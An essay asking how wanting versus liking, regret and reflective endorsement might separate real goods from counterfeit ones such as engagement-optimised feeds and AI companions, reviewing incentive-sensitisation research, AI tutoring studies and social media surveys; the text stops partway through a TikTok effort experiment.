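# Wanting, liking and reflective endorsement as tests for counterfeit goods

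## What a counterfeit good is and what a test for one must do

A counterfeit good is something people pursue as an instance of a good such as friendship, knowledge or play, but that lacks what makes that good beneficial. A person who flatters someone to get a loan is a counterfeit friend. In trade law, "counterfeit goods" are forged products such as handbags, but here "good" has the meaning philosophers of well-being give it, which is anything that makes a life go better for the person living it. The problem is old, but it has become a practical one now that software supplies company, explanations and amusement to very many people, and the companies that run it learn about its effects largely from how much people use it.

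### Lists of goods and hollow instances

Theories of well-being aim to identify what is good for a person in itself, not what is merely useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sorts them into three families. Hedonists say that pleasure is good in itself, desire theorists say that getting what you want is, and objective list theorists name several things that do not reduce to either. The philosopher Brad Hooker gives a typical short list: pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, omits pleasure, adds health and aesthetic experience, and notes that list theorists disagree about play.

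A list like this names types of goods, but people benefit from instances of them, such as a particular friendship or piece of knowledge. So it matters a great deal what counts as an instance. Reichlin discusses a friend who stays silent while others belittle you behind your back. Onlookers could fairly conclude that she had only been pretending to be your friend, though you would have noticed nothing.

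People who choose their own friends have always run this risk. It is worse with an optimiser, meaning any system that adjusts its output to raise a score, because somebody must first define "friendship" as something the system can count. The optimiser will then supply whatever counts as friendship, which might be warm messages, remembered birthdays and a reply at two in the morning. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in the recommender system, then a count of daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market. They criticise preference data for mixing people's values with impulse, social pressure and addiction, so that compulsive scrolling can pass for connection. They propose a richer representation of what people think a real relationship consists of, which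 they concede is still mostly theoretical.

This problem also arises for people who don't accept an objective list. A hedonist can call a thing counterfeit if it promises pleasure and delivers little, and a desire theorist can say the same of a thing people chase only because they are misinformed about it. An objective list adds a more awkward possibility, familiar from Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine, that something can be counterfeit even though people both want and enjoy it.

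### Company, learning and play

The example now getting the most attention is companionship without a companion who cares. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72 percent had used AI companions and one in three had chosen one over a real person for a serious conversation. Lange argues that the norms of personal relationships presuppose that each party's contributions come from that party, and that no outsider controls how either engages or replaces one of them while the relationship nominally continues. A companion chatbot meets none of these conditions, because its provider can rewrite it at will. In February 2023, Luka removed sexual roleplay from its companion app Replika, and returning users described their companion as a cold, distant, different person. Lange calls one result of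 this arrangement "normative hollowing", in which the interaction draws commitment from the user but nobody inside it bears the obligations that commitment normally creates.

*The Illusion of Friendship* (Islam, 2026) reaches a similar verdict more directly, arguing that a chatbot lacks consciousness, intention and accountability, all of which a true friend needs. But it also shows that the verdict depends on the account of friendship. Aristotle required mutual goodwill. On an Epicurean view, a friend is someone whose presence reduces fear and increases well-being, and reciprocity may not be necessary. Confucian ethics gives weight to unequal relationships and judges goodwill by steady conduct, since nobody can inspect intentions. By the Epicurean standard, a lonely person whom a chatbot calms every night might already have what matters. The main question seems to be whether friendship benefits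 people only through what it does for them, or partly because somebody is there.

Feeling that one has learned without gaining the knowledge is an easier example, because knowledge can be tested. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned physics students to active classes or to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors, with identical content and handouts. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less.

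Chatbots can produce the same mismatch. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) had 85 participants work with either a standard chatbot or one of three versions designed to make them think. On a task of explaining a concept, users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 and scored 1.90 out of 3. Users of a version that prompted them to explain things themselves rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. The score differences on that task could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer for a harder puzzle, where people who got guided hints scored 45 percent higher than the standard group. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) calls the general worry the "satisfaction-effectiveness inversion". Smooth conversation and instant answers earn an AI tutor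 high ratings but may remove the struggle that produces learning.

The inversion doesn't always hold, though. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions, perhaps because advanced students judge their own learning better. Chatbots don't always supply the counterfeit, either. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI. Access to AI raised scores on an unaided test by 7.2 percentage points straight afterwards and by 3.9 points a week later. Students who mostly had the chatbot explain things kept an advantage. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays on the day but had no advantage left when they wrote unaided a week later.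 This comparison is weak evidence, because the students chose how to use the tool and only 9 percent of the AI users, a handful of people, were pure delegators. Still, it suggests that the same product, used under the same conditions, can give one student knowledge and another only the appearance of it. Enjoyment may not distinguish the two, either. Students with AI access reported 11 percent more enjoyment, and in Contractor and Reyes's model of the task, both tutoring and delegation make the work more agreeable.

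The slot machine is the standard example of play reduced to compulsion. People ordinarily play freely, for its own sake, and can stop. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Stange and colleagues, 2017) describes "losses disguised as wins", in which a player stakes 20 cents, gets 15 back, and responds physiologically as if to a win. These frequent small payouts make the session smoother and seem to promote an absorbed state that Dixon and colleagues call "dark flow". Players describe a trance-like "zone", and according to *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect*, problem gamblers report positive feelings while in it, though they may spend more time or money than they had planned. So this counterfeit of play can feel good while it lasts, but the player arguably lacks control over whether to continue.

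### Why engagement cannot settle the matter

Engagement is logged behaviour such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. Both real and counterfeit goods attract it. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) imagines a user who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. The user may like such videos and want more. Or the user may have found the video merely eye-catching and think the genre a waste of time, may have been hate-watching, or may have stopped scrolling because a spouse was talking. The log entry is the same in each case. Brown builds on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that a person's preferences cannot be inferred from actions alone. In Brown's example, someone watching a smoker light up cannot tell whether the smoker is content or ashamed.

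Some of the noise from the talking spouse averages out with enough evenings of data. But in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) identify an error that more data of the same kind will not remove, even for a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been kind, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the crisps away.

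In their model a person has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and the thoughtful side's preferences are the ones that count. After each item on a feed there is a probability *q* that the thoughtful side still wants more. Once it is done, further items are worth nothing to it. Separately, each item has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive side, in which case the person moves on to the next item without deciding anything. The expected length of a session then works out as

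1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*) items,

where the left-hand term counts the items the person had a use for and the right-hand term counts the overrun.

Two feeds can have the same average session length but benefit a person by very different amounts. In one, *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0, so a session averages ten items, all of them wanted. In the other, *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 8/9, so a session also averages ten items, but two are wanted and eight are overrun. Suppose a wanted item is worth 6, an overrun item is worth nothing, and the time each item takes would be worth 1 if spent elsewhere. An average session then leaves the person 50 better off with the first feed and 2 better off with the second.

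Return visits are slightly better evidence. In the model, the thoughtful side decides whether to open the app at all, so coming back shows that a visit is worth something on balance. But someone who gains 2 from a visit comes back as readily as someone who gains 50, and a return prompted by habit or a notification is even weaker evidence. Companies still treat returns as a good sign. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says the company tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows the product is useful. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to for the value they get and not from compulsion. It also says that acceptable reliance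 is the kind a person would endorse on reflection. The distinction between value and compulsion seems right, but nobody can tell from a usage log which of them brought a person back.

### The candidate signals

So the evidence has to come from somewhere else, and there are four main candidates. Wanting without liking means wanting something more than one enjoys it, a split for which neuroscientists have found a basis in the brain. Low enjoyment means getting little pleasure from the thing, however strongly one wants it. Regret is the later judgement that one should have used the time or made the choice differently. Reflective endorsement fails when people's choices differ from what they approve of after informed and unhurried thought. In the terms *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) uses to distinguish values from mere preferences, this is a gap between what you want and what you want to want.

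Reichlin's account gives these signals some philosophical support. If people badly want a thing but are very often dissatisfied when they get it, Reichlin concludes that the desire is deceptive. Real goods, on this account, give lasting satisfaction, and people miss them when they are gone. However, Reichlin applies these marks to whole kinds of good, across most people, and warns that applying them anew in each situation would invite mistakes. A test for counterfeits has to judge particular cases, such as whether one evening's conversation offers the good of friendship, even when everyone agrees that friendship is good. A single mark can also mislead. Replika's users grieved after the 2023 update, which shows that they missed something but doesn't settle whether they had lost a friend.

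### What a test has to do

A usable test must first of all produce few false passes, cases where a counterfeit good passes as real. If the test were "Does the person feel good during it?", the slot machine zone would be a false pass.

A test must also avoid false alarms, which occur when it flags a real good as counterfeit. Reichlin points out that friendship can take effort and involve sharing a friend's sadness. A test that flagged every unpleasant evening would therefore condemn many sound friendships. False alarms are easy to underrate because real goods may well be more common than counterfeits. Suppose that one hour in ten is counterfeit and that a test errs on 10 percent of both real and counterfeit hours. Out of 1,000 hours, it flags 90 of the 100 counterfeit ones and 90 of the 900 real ones. A system that acted on these flags would take away as many real hours as counterfeit ones.

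The remaining requirement is that a test can be run at scale and stays informative once a system is optimising for it. The learning experiments show how hard it is to have both. Contractor and Reyes detected the vanishing advantage with purpose-written tests and a second supervised session a week later, and Eleftheriou and colleagues had a researcher grade open answers by hand. Such measures are hard to fake but much too slow to run on every conversation, and there is no exam for friendship. A one-tap question ("did you learn a lot?") is quick enough to ask everyone, and it probably tracks learning to some extent as long as nobody is trying to get more positive answers. If a tutor is trained to get them, fluent, effortless explanations may produce them without the learning. A signal that works well for research can therefore be a poor training target.

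### Four evenings

Any test can be made to look good on a slot machine. Four harder cases, each an hour every evening, give the candidates more to do:

- Talking with a friend. The two have known each other for years. Some evenings are fun, and on others the friend is low and the hour is hard going.
- Talking with a companion chatbot. It is warm, it remembers yesterday's conversation and it is never busy. The user knows that it is a program.
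- Watching short videos. A recommender system picks each one. The viewer usually means to stop after ten minutes, and now and then learns something or laughs out loud.
- Practising the piano badly. The player is an adult beginner who stumbles through the same two pages, improves very slowly and will never perform for anyone.

The four are identical in time spent and regularity. Most people would count the friend and the piano as real goods, so a test that flags either as counterfeit is probably wrong. The other two are less settled. Epicureans and Aristotelians could disagree about the chatbot even if they knew every fact about the user's evenings, and an hour of videos may well be partly rest or amusement and partly watching that went on too long.

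## How the brain separates wanting from liking

People mostly want what they enjoy, and researchers long treated wanting and liking as a single thing called reward. If a rat pressed a lever for sugar, they inferred that it found sugar pleasant. Since 1989, Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, two psychologists at the University of Michigan, have argued that wanting a reward and liking it come from different brain processes, and that one can change without the other. If they are right, a person could pursue something every evening and get little pleasure from it. The first candidate signal, wanting without liking, is meant to detect such cases.

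### What the quotation marks mean

In ordinary speech, wanting is a conscious desire and liking is felt enjoyment. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, put both words in quotation marks to show that they mean something else. They use "liking", or hedonic impact, for a basic process of evaluation that normally produces conscious pleasure but can occur without it. They use "wanting", or incentive salience, for the process that draws an animal towards a thing and gets it to pursue and consume it. This process can also occur without awareness.

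Incentive salience attaches mainly to cues, such as the smell of a bakery. It makes the smell attractive and attention-grabbing, rather than just a sign that there is bread nearby. Wanting that comes from a considered plan can lack this attraction. For example, someone who books a dental appointment wants to go, in the ordinary sense, but isn't attracted by the prospect of treatment.

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to two psychologists. Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue takes on some of the motivational power of the reward it predicts. Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that this power depends on the state of the body, so the smell of food attracts a hungry person much more than a full one. "Wanting" can therefore rise and fall within minutes, even though the person's knowledge of the reward stays the same.

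The clearest human example of "wanting" without awareness is an experiment with cocaine users. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) recounts it. On one day the users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too low to produce any feeling or detectable change in the heart or circulation. The users said both buttons were worthless and insisted they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A questionnaire would have missed this, because it records only the desires people know they have.

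### Measuring the two in a rat

The usual measures of reward are how much an animal eats, which option it chooses and how hard it works. All three measure "wanting". Inferring "liking" from them assumes that the two go together, which is the point in dispute. A separate measure of "liking" has to work on an animal that has done nothing to get the reward.

Researchers can measure "liking" from facial reactions to taste. Human babies react differently to sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, apes and monkeys make similar faces, and rats make related ones. In the taste-reactivity method, a researcher runs a small amount of liquid into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube, films the face from below, and scores the film in slow motion. Tongue protrusions and paw licks count as "liking", while gapes, chin rubs and flailing forelimbs count as disgust. Some of these actions come in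 long bouts, so the scorer counts those in blocks of a few seconds to keep one kind of movement from dominating the total.

Researchers measure "wanting" by how quickly an animal approaches a reward, how hard it works to get it, and how it responds to cues that signal it. Rats will often sniff and nibble a metal lever that signals sugar, and they will work just to make a reward cue appear.

The face method has an obvious limit, which is that it works for tastes. Nobody has an equivalent for the pleasure of a conversation.

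### Taking dopamine away and adding it

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger, produced the pleasure of rewards. If so, a rat without dopamine should get no pleasure from sugar. Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons and studied the 12 that kept refusing all food throughout the first round of tests and had to be fed by tube. Eight of these had lost more than 98 percent of the dopamine in the neostriatum, one of its main target areas. Three of those eight had lost over 99 percent both there and in the nucleus accumbens, also a target and central to reward.

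The depleted rats made as many "liking" reactions to sugar water as healthy rats did, and more to a strong solution than to a weak one. They also showed the usual disgust at bitter quinine.

Berridge and Robinson ran two further experiments to check whether these faces were only brainstem reflexes, produced without the rest of the brain. In the first, they gave the depleted rats a new sweet taste and then made them ill with lithium chloride, three times. The rats' reactions to the taste changed from "liking" to disgust, as healthy rats' reactions did. Rats whose brainstem has been cut off from the forebrain cannot learn this. In the second, they gave the depleted rats diazepam, a sedative that makes food more pleasant to healthy rats, and their "liking" reactions increased too. The most severely depleted group had only three rats, but the larger groups gave the same results.

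Raising dopamine increases pursuit of a reward without increasing pleasure. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* summarises studies in which rats with raised dopamine ran more eagerly towards sweet food, ate more and worked harder for it, while manipulating dopamine consistently did not change "liking". In an earlier experiment by Berridge and Elliot Valenstein, electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus made rats eat avidly, but their faces showed no extra "liking" and, if anything, more disgust. This experiment is weaker evidence on its own because the stimulation affects many systems besides dopamine.

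The human results, though limited, agree. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, drugs that block dopamine receptors reduce how much people say they want more of a food or drug, but not how pleasant they say it is. *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016) describes the circuits for "wanting" as large and robust and those for "liking" as smaller and fragile. If so, "wanting" may be easier to amplify than "liking".

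Researchers still disagree about what dopamine does. *Putting desire on a budget* cites work by John Salamone in which changing rats' dopamine altered how much effort they would spend on their preferred food, but not which food they preferred when all of it was free. On this reading, dopamine makes animals more willing to work for a reward without making the reward more attractive. On both readings dopamine affects pursuit but not pleasure, so the dispute matters less to the question of counterfeit goods than it might seem.

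### A cue for a disgusting taste

"Wanting" might still be only the memory of past pleasure. Berridge and Mike Robinson (not the Robinson who co-founded the theory) tested this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They taught 12 rats that whenever a certain lever slid out of the wall, a solution three times as salty as seawater would run into their mouths. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever signalled sugar, and a third signalled nothing.

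After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the animals had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. Every time they had tasted the solution, it had disgusted them. The third lever still did not interest them. Once the rats' salt levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less.

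The explanation uses an equation from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Slightly simplified, it is

*V* = *r* + log *κ* + *γV*′,

where *V* is the cue's pull at this moment, *r* is the value the animal has learned to give it, *κ* stands for the current state of the brain and body, and *γV*′ is the discounted value of whatever the cue predicts will come next. Suppose *r* is −2 and ignore the last term. In the ordinary state *κ* is 1, so log *κ* is 0 and the cue repels the rat at −2. If salt hunger raises log *κ* to 5, the same cue attracts it at +3, and the rat has had nothing to relearn. The state has to be added for this to work, because multiplying a negative value by a positive number could never make it positive. It also has to be specific to salt, or the third lever would have become attractive too.

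This experiment separates "wanting" from remembered pleasure, but not from pleasure altogether. When the rats tasted the salt again later that day, they "liked" it, and most had already made some "liking" reactions to the lever. Their new craving was a good guide to what their bodies lacked. Dopamine's role here is also uncertain, since *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens left rats' salt appetite intact.

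### Wanting what hurts

A stronger test would use an object that never becomes pleasant. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used a metal rod that gave a mild electric shock when touched. They had made neurons light-sensitive in the rats' central amygdala, a region involved in both desire and fear, and a laser switched those neurons on whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats got the same laser light, but their neurons could not respond to it.

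The control rats touched the rod once or twice, then kept away, and many heaped bedding around it, as rats do with a threat. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched each time but came back. They climbed over a barrier to reach the rod, and in another chamber they worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the rod. When Warlow and colleagues paired the same stimulation with sugar or cocaine in other rats, the animals 87 percent of the time chose the reward that came with the laser.

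Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment and found that stimulating only the neurons with one type of dopamine receptor, D1, was enough to produce the same effect. These rats took about 14 shocks a session, compared with fewer than 2 for controls, even though the researchers stopped any session at 20 shocks. When the laser stayed off for a day, contacts fell to less than 15 percent of their earlier level, and they rose again when the researchers turned it back on.

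The rats are unlikely to have accepted the shocks just because the laser felt pleasant. Some of them did work for the laser when it was available on its own, but 11 of the 35 rats tested for this did not, and they sought out the rod anyway. Any rat could also have received the laser without a shock by sitting near the rod without touching it, and none did so. Numbness is also an unlikely explanation, because the rats flinched and quickly began to avoid the rod once the laser was off.

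The most informative control was a dummy rod, which looked much the same and triggered the laser but gave no shock. If the rats were after the laser, they should have found the dummy at least as attractive as the real rod. In the 2025 experiment, the two stimulated groups touched the dummy 18 and 20 times on average, and the control rats touched it 26 times. Nguyen and Berridge conclude that the shocks added to the attraction.

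The stimulated rats touched the harmless rod at least as often as the painful one, so the laser may mainly have stopped the shocks from putting them off. But that would not explain why they chewed the rod or worked to hear its sound. The rats also seem to have wanted the rod, not the pain. Warlow and colleagues describe them holding a paw back for a moment, as if to avoid a shock, before moving too close out of fascination. Neither study directly measured the rats' pleasure at the rod, but their flinching makes it hard to believe they felt much.

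### From sensitisation to addiction

Something other than lasers would have to amplify "wanting" in human addicts. Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that drugs do this, and called their account the incentive-sensitisation theory.

Some effects of a drug grow with repeated use, which is called sensitisation and is the opposite of tolerance. In vulnerable people, taking a drug repeatedly with breaks in between makes the dopamine system more reactive, so the drug releases more dopamine than before. This change can last for years after the person stops. Because dopamine drives "wanting" and not "liking", the pull of the drug grows while the pleasure does not. Learning ties that pull to the drug and its cues, so urges come in bursts when the person sees or vividly imagines the drug, and stress makes them stronger. Cravings also depend on context. For example, flight attendants who smoke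 typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over.

The theory requires only that "wanting" grow out of proportion. Pleasure need not decline, although a figure in the 1993 paper showed it declining, and Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame for the misunderstanding that followed. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more while their liking for it stayed high and stable, so someone looking only for low enjoyment would have missed them.

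The theory also does not cover everyone who uses drugs. Between 25 and 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted. Many others take drugs for company, pleasure or relief, and can stop.

The most striking human evidence comes from medicated Parkinson's patients. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and patients who take no medication are less prone than other people to drug abuse and behavioural addictions. Some of the drugs that treat the disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Most patients on these drugs are unaffected, but up to 45 percent develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, sex, binge eating or internet use. Other patients take far more than the prescribed amount of L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and some visit several neurologists to get it, though they do not like the medicine more than other patients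 do. In brain scans of such patients, the amount of dopamine that L-dopa released correlated with how compulsively they wanted the drug but not with how much they liked it. This is the closest the human evidence comes to an experiment, because doctors changed the dopamine signal and the urges followed.

Robinson and Berridge originally meant the theory only for drugs, but they now think it may also apply to some people who gamble, binge on food or use pornography compulsively, and whose brains react unusually strongly to the relevant cues. Brain scans alone cannot show whether this reactivity came before or after the behaviour. Animal studies suggest it could develop without a drug, through exposure to uncertain rewards such as those from slot machines. Rats are more attracted to a cue that is followed by a reward half the time than to one that always is. Exposure to uncertain rewards also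 makes them respond more strongly to amphetamine later, much as earlier doses of a drug would.

### Habit, relief and weak control

Robinson and Berridge argue that the desire to escape withdrawal does not fully explain addiction. For much of the twentieth century, the standard explanation was that people start taking a drug for pleasure, their bodies build up an opposing reaction, and they end up taking the drug to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people do this, but they object that withdrawal fades within days or weeks, while relapse often comes months or years later. They add that cocaine is highly addictive although its withdrawal symptoms are fairly mild.

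A modern version of the relief account holds that addicts have too little dopamine activity, and some scans do find fewer dopamine receptors in their brains. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy use may have caused the loss, and that sensitisation would not show in a scanner, which is an unfamiliar place with no drugs in it. Cocaine users who prepared the drug with their usual equipment did show the heightened response, which supports the point about setting. But the reply makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute a low reading to missing cues.

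Other researchers explain addiction as habit. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie, for example, was once recommending apples to a visitor as a way to avoid cigarettes when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking one. Robinson and Berridge object that habits of this kind take over when attention lapses, whereas an addict may have to raise money, find a seller and negotiate, which takes ingenuity. They add that many researchers now call any behaviour a habit if it continues after the reward has lost its value, but strong "wanting" would produce that too. The point about ingenuity is a good one for heroin, but it is much weaker for anything that takes a single tap on a phone, where habit could explain a great deal of use without any unusual "wanting".

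The remaining alternative explanation is impaired control, the view that drugs or earlier weaknesses in the frontal cortex leave people less able to restrain themselves. Robinson and Berridge accept this as part of the explanation but maintain that the excessive urge is the main problem. The two are hard to tell apart in a particular person because a strong urge and weak restraint can lead to the same behaviour.

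Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory, and most of the central rat experiments come from Berridge's laboratory. The evidence that pursuit and pleasure can separate looks stronger than the evidence that sensitisation is the main cause of addiction. Someone who explains addiction by habit or relief could accept the results with dopamine-depleted rats and still disagree with Robinson and Berridge about why people relapse.

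### From the laboratory to a product

The laboratory work shows only that strong pursuit does not prove that the pursuer is getting pleasure. It does not show that people want any given product without liking it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats wanting without liking as a departure from the norm that often involves artificial interference with dopamine, and the experiments fit that description. Producing the split in rats took a toxin, an electrode or a laser, and in people it is clearest with addictive drugs and dopamine medication.

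Cues also trigger "wanting" in ordinary life. A message from an old friend can grab attention and prompt an urge to reply just as a notification from a video app can, so finding that a product triggers "wanting" would not distinguish it from a friendship. Researchers would have to measure pursuit and pleasure separately in the same people and find that a gap had grown between them. In humans they mostly do this by asking, which captures only the conscious wanting and liking that people can report. The cocaine users who pressed one button more while insisting that they were treating both alike would have reported no gap.

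## Whether feeds and AI companions are wanted more than they are liked

Most studies of whether people want social media more than they like it have used questionnaires, which are cheap and can reach large samples. Two more recent projects went beyond questionnaires. One required people to work for time on TikTok, and the other had about 2,000 adults talk to an AI every weekday for a month.

### Asking about urges and enjoyment

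Ihssen and Wadsley (2021), in *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, pooled three online surveys of 358 young adults, mostly students at Durham University. In two of the surveys, 240 people rated four statements about wanting, such as that seeing their phone gave them a strong desire to check Facebook, Twitter, Instagram or Snapchat. They also rated four about liking, such as "Using social media makes me happy". Everyone reported how long they spent on social media, how often they checked it, and whether it caused problems such as giving up other activities or failing to cut down.

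Wanting social media was only weakly correlated with liking it (0.22). Wanting correlated with frequent checking (0.57) and problematic use (0.63), while liking correlated with neither (0.02 and −0.04).

The theory of incentive sensitisation predicts roughly this pattern, but the wording of the questions probably accounts for some of it. The wanting statements are about urges to check, so people who agree with them would be expected to check often. The problem-use questions also cover growing urges, and restlessness after a while without checking. The liking statements mention neither urges nor checking, so they were less likely to predict how often people check or whether they report problem use.

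Wadsley and Ihssen (2022) found a less clear result in a follow-up, *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*. They preregistered their predictions, recruited 411 people and used a different scale for problem use. This time wanting and liking correlated at 0.38, and liking predicted all three outcomes. The table shows the percentage of the variation between people that liking explained by itself, and how much wanting added.

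| | 2021: liking alone | 2021: added by wanting | 2022: liking alone | 2022: added by wanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem use | 0.1 | 43.4 | 5.4 | 12.4 |
| Frequency of checking | 0.9 | 32.5 | 6.0 | 12.9 |
| Time spent | 1.8 | 10.9 | 5.3 | 2.1 |

In 2022, wanting still predicted checking and problem use better than liking did, though by a much smaller margin. Liking was slightly better at predicting time spent. Perhaps urges lead people to open the app and enjoyment helps to keep them there.

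The follow-up also tested for wanting without relying on self-report. Participants pressed keys to move towards or away from logos on a screen. They took 666 milliseconds on average to approach a social media logo and 784 to approach the logo of an app such as Maps or Weather. The sample as a whole showed this bias. It was slightly stronger in people who checked often, but it explained less than 2 percent of the variation in checking and did not predict problem use.

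Asking people whether a social media logo made them want to check the app was a simpler measure, but it did no better. In 2021, people who said it did also reported more problem use, with a correlation of 0.44. In 2022, Wadsley and Ihssen subtracted each person's reaction to logos of other kinds of app, and the correlation dropped to 0.08, too small to distinguish from chance. Some people may just react strongly to any app's logo, or agree readily with statements.

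Lakatos, Kovács and colleagues (2025), in *Wanting and liking of Facebook functions and their correlation to problematic use*, surveyed 1,436 people and again found that wanting was associated with heavier and more problematic use, while liking had only marginal and inconsistent links to either. They also asked separately about ten kinds of Facebook notification. Features for communicating with other people contributed most to Facebook's addictive potential, and those for general information contributed least. This is a problem for using wanting as a sign of a counterfeit, because Facebook's users are most likely to get some real friendship from other people's messages.

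All of these surveys measured people only once, so they can't show whether heavy use makes people want social media more or whether people who already want it more become heavy users.

### Why people's wanting is hard to measure

Wanting and liking are hard to measure separately in people, partly because people may not be able to tell them apart. File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”*, recount Robinson and Berridge's 1993 worry that someone who notices that an urge has faded may conclude that the pleasure has faded too. The measures that work in rats also don't transfer well to people. People can fake a facial expression, and it is hard to say how much work someone should be willing to do for an evening on social media.

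Pool et al. (2016), in *Measuring wanting and liking from animals to humans*, point to another source of confusion, which they call expected pleasantness. Someone asked how much they want to open TikTok may answer by predicting how pleasant it would be. That prediction differs from both the pull of a notification and the pleasure they will actually feel. A question about wanting can therefore become a second question about liking, and the answers then won't show a real gap between the two. The overlapping questions in the Durham surveys would instead have made wanting look more distinctive than it was.

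File and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking about willpower. A recovering drinker may honestly say that they don't want a drink and still need a great deal of willpower to refuse one. They surveyed 749 adults recruited through social media and a Hungarian news site. Of these, 679 said they had done something too much in the past year, such as drinking, gaming or using social media. These people imagined being about to do it again, then rated how they would feel and how much willpower they would need to hold back. People who used a substance or did an activity more intensely expected to need more willpower, but liking hardly varied with intensity.

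The willpower question also has problems. The clearest result came from asking how hard it would be to abstain for the 24 hours after finishing. The questions about holding back beforehand or stopping midway gave no time period, and File and colleagues suspect that this difference inflated the result. How much effort it takes to resist something also depends on what it is and why someone is resisting it. Most people would need willpower to cancel an evening with a close friend, but that doesn't count against the friend.

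Indirect measures have not yet given consistent results. In *Effects of acute psychosocial stress on cue‐reactivity, attentional bias and implicit associations*, Kessling, Müller and colleagues compared women with and without problematic social network use. Stress affected both groups' cravings when they saw social network cues, but the cues seemed, at least at first, to attract the attention of the women without problematic use more strongly. Heck et al. (2025) reviewed research on human sign-tracking, the tendency to approach the signal of a reward, as rats do when they nibble a lever that predicts sugar. They concluded that people do show it, but that the studies differ greatly and the field needs better validated ones.

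### Working for TikTok

Animal researchers often measure wanting by how hard an animal will work for a reward. In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues adapted this approach to apps. In their first experiment, 95 people aged 18 to 27, all with TikTok accounts, visited a laboratory in Cambridge twice, about a week apart. They worked to earn time on TikTok in one session and time on Netflix in the other.

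The work was clicking a mouse. The researchers first measured how fast each person could click. They then made 64 offers, each with a set level of effort and a reward of two to five points. The easiest level meant clicking at 30 percent of one's top speed for 8 seconds, and the hardest meant 90 percent for 17 seconds. Anyone who declined an offer waited for the same length of time and got one point. Participants believed their points would decide how much of a ten-minute break they could spend on the app rather than reading magazines, but everyone got the same app time. During the break they rated three times how pleasant they were finding it.

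Gunschera and colleagues then fitted a model to each person's choices. In the version that fitted best, the probability of accepting an offer is

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), with *s* = *α* + *bR* − *cE*²,

where *R* is the reward, *E* is the effort, and *b* and *c* are how much the person cares about each. The remaining term, *α*, is a general readiness to accept, whatever the offer. If the reward and the effort exactly cancel out, someone with an *α* of 0 accepts half the time and someone with an *α* of 1 accepts 73 percent of the time. Gunschera and colleagues use *α* as their measure of wanting.

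On this measure, people wanted TikTok and Netflix about equally. The evidence for that is weak, since the data were only about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. People found TikTok less pleasant, so the gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok. The evidence for this larger gap was strong, since the data were about 145 times as likely if it existed as if it did not. Readiness to click and pleasantness have no common unit, so the size of TikTok's gap is meaningful only in comparison with Netflix's.

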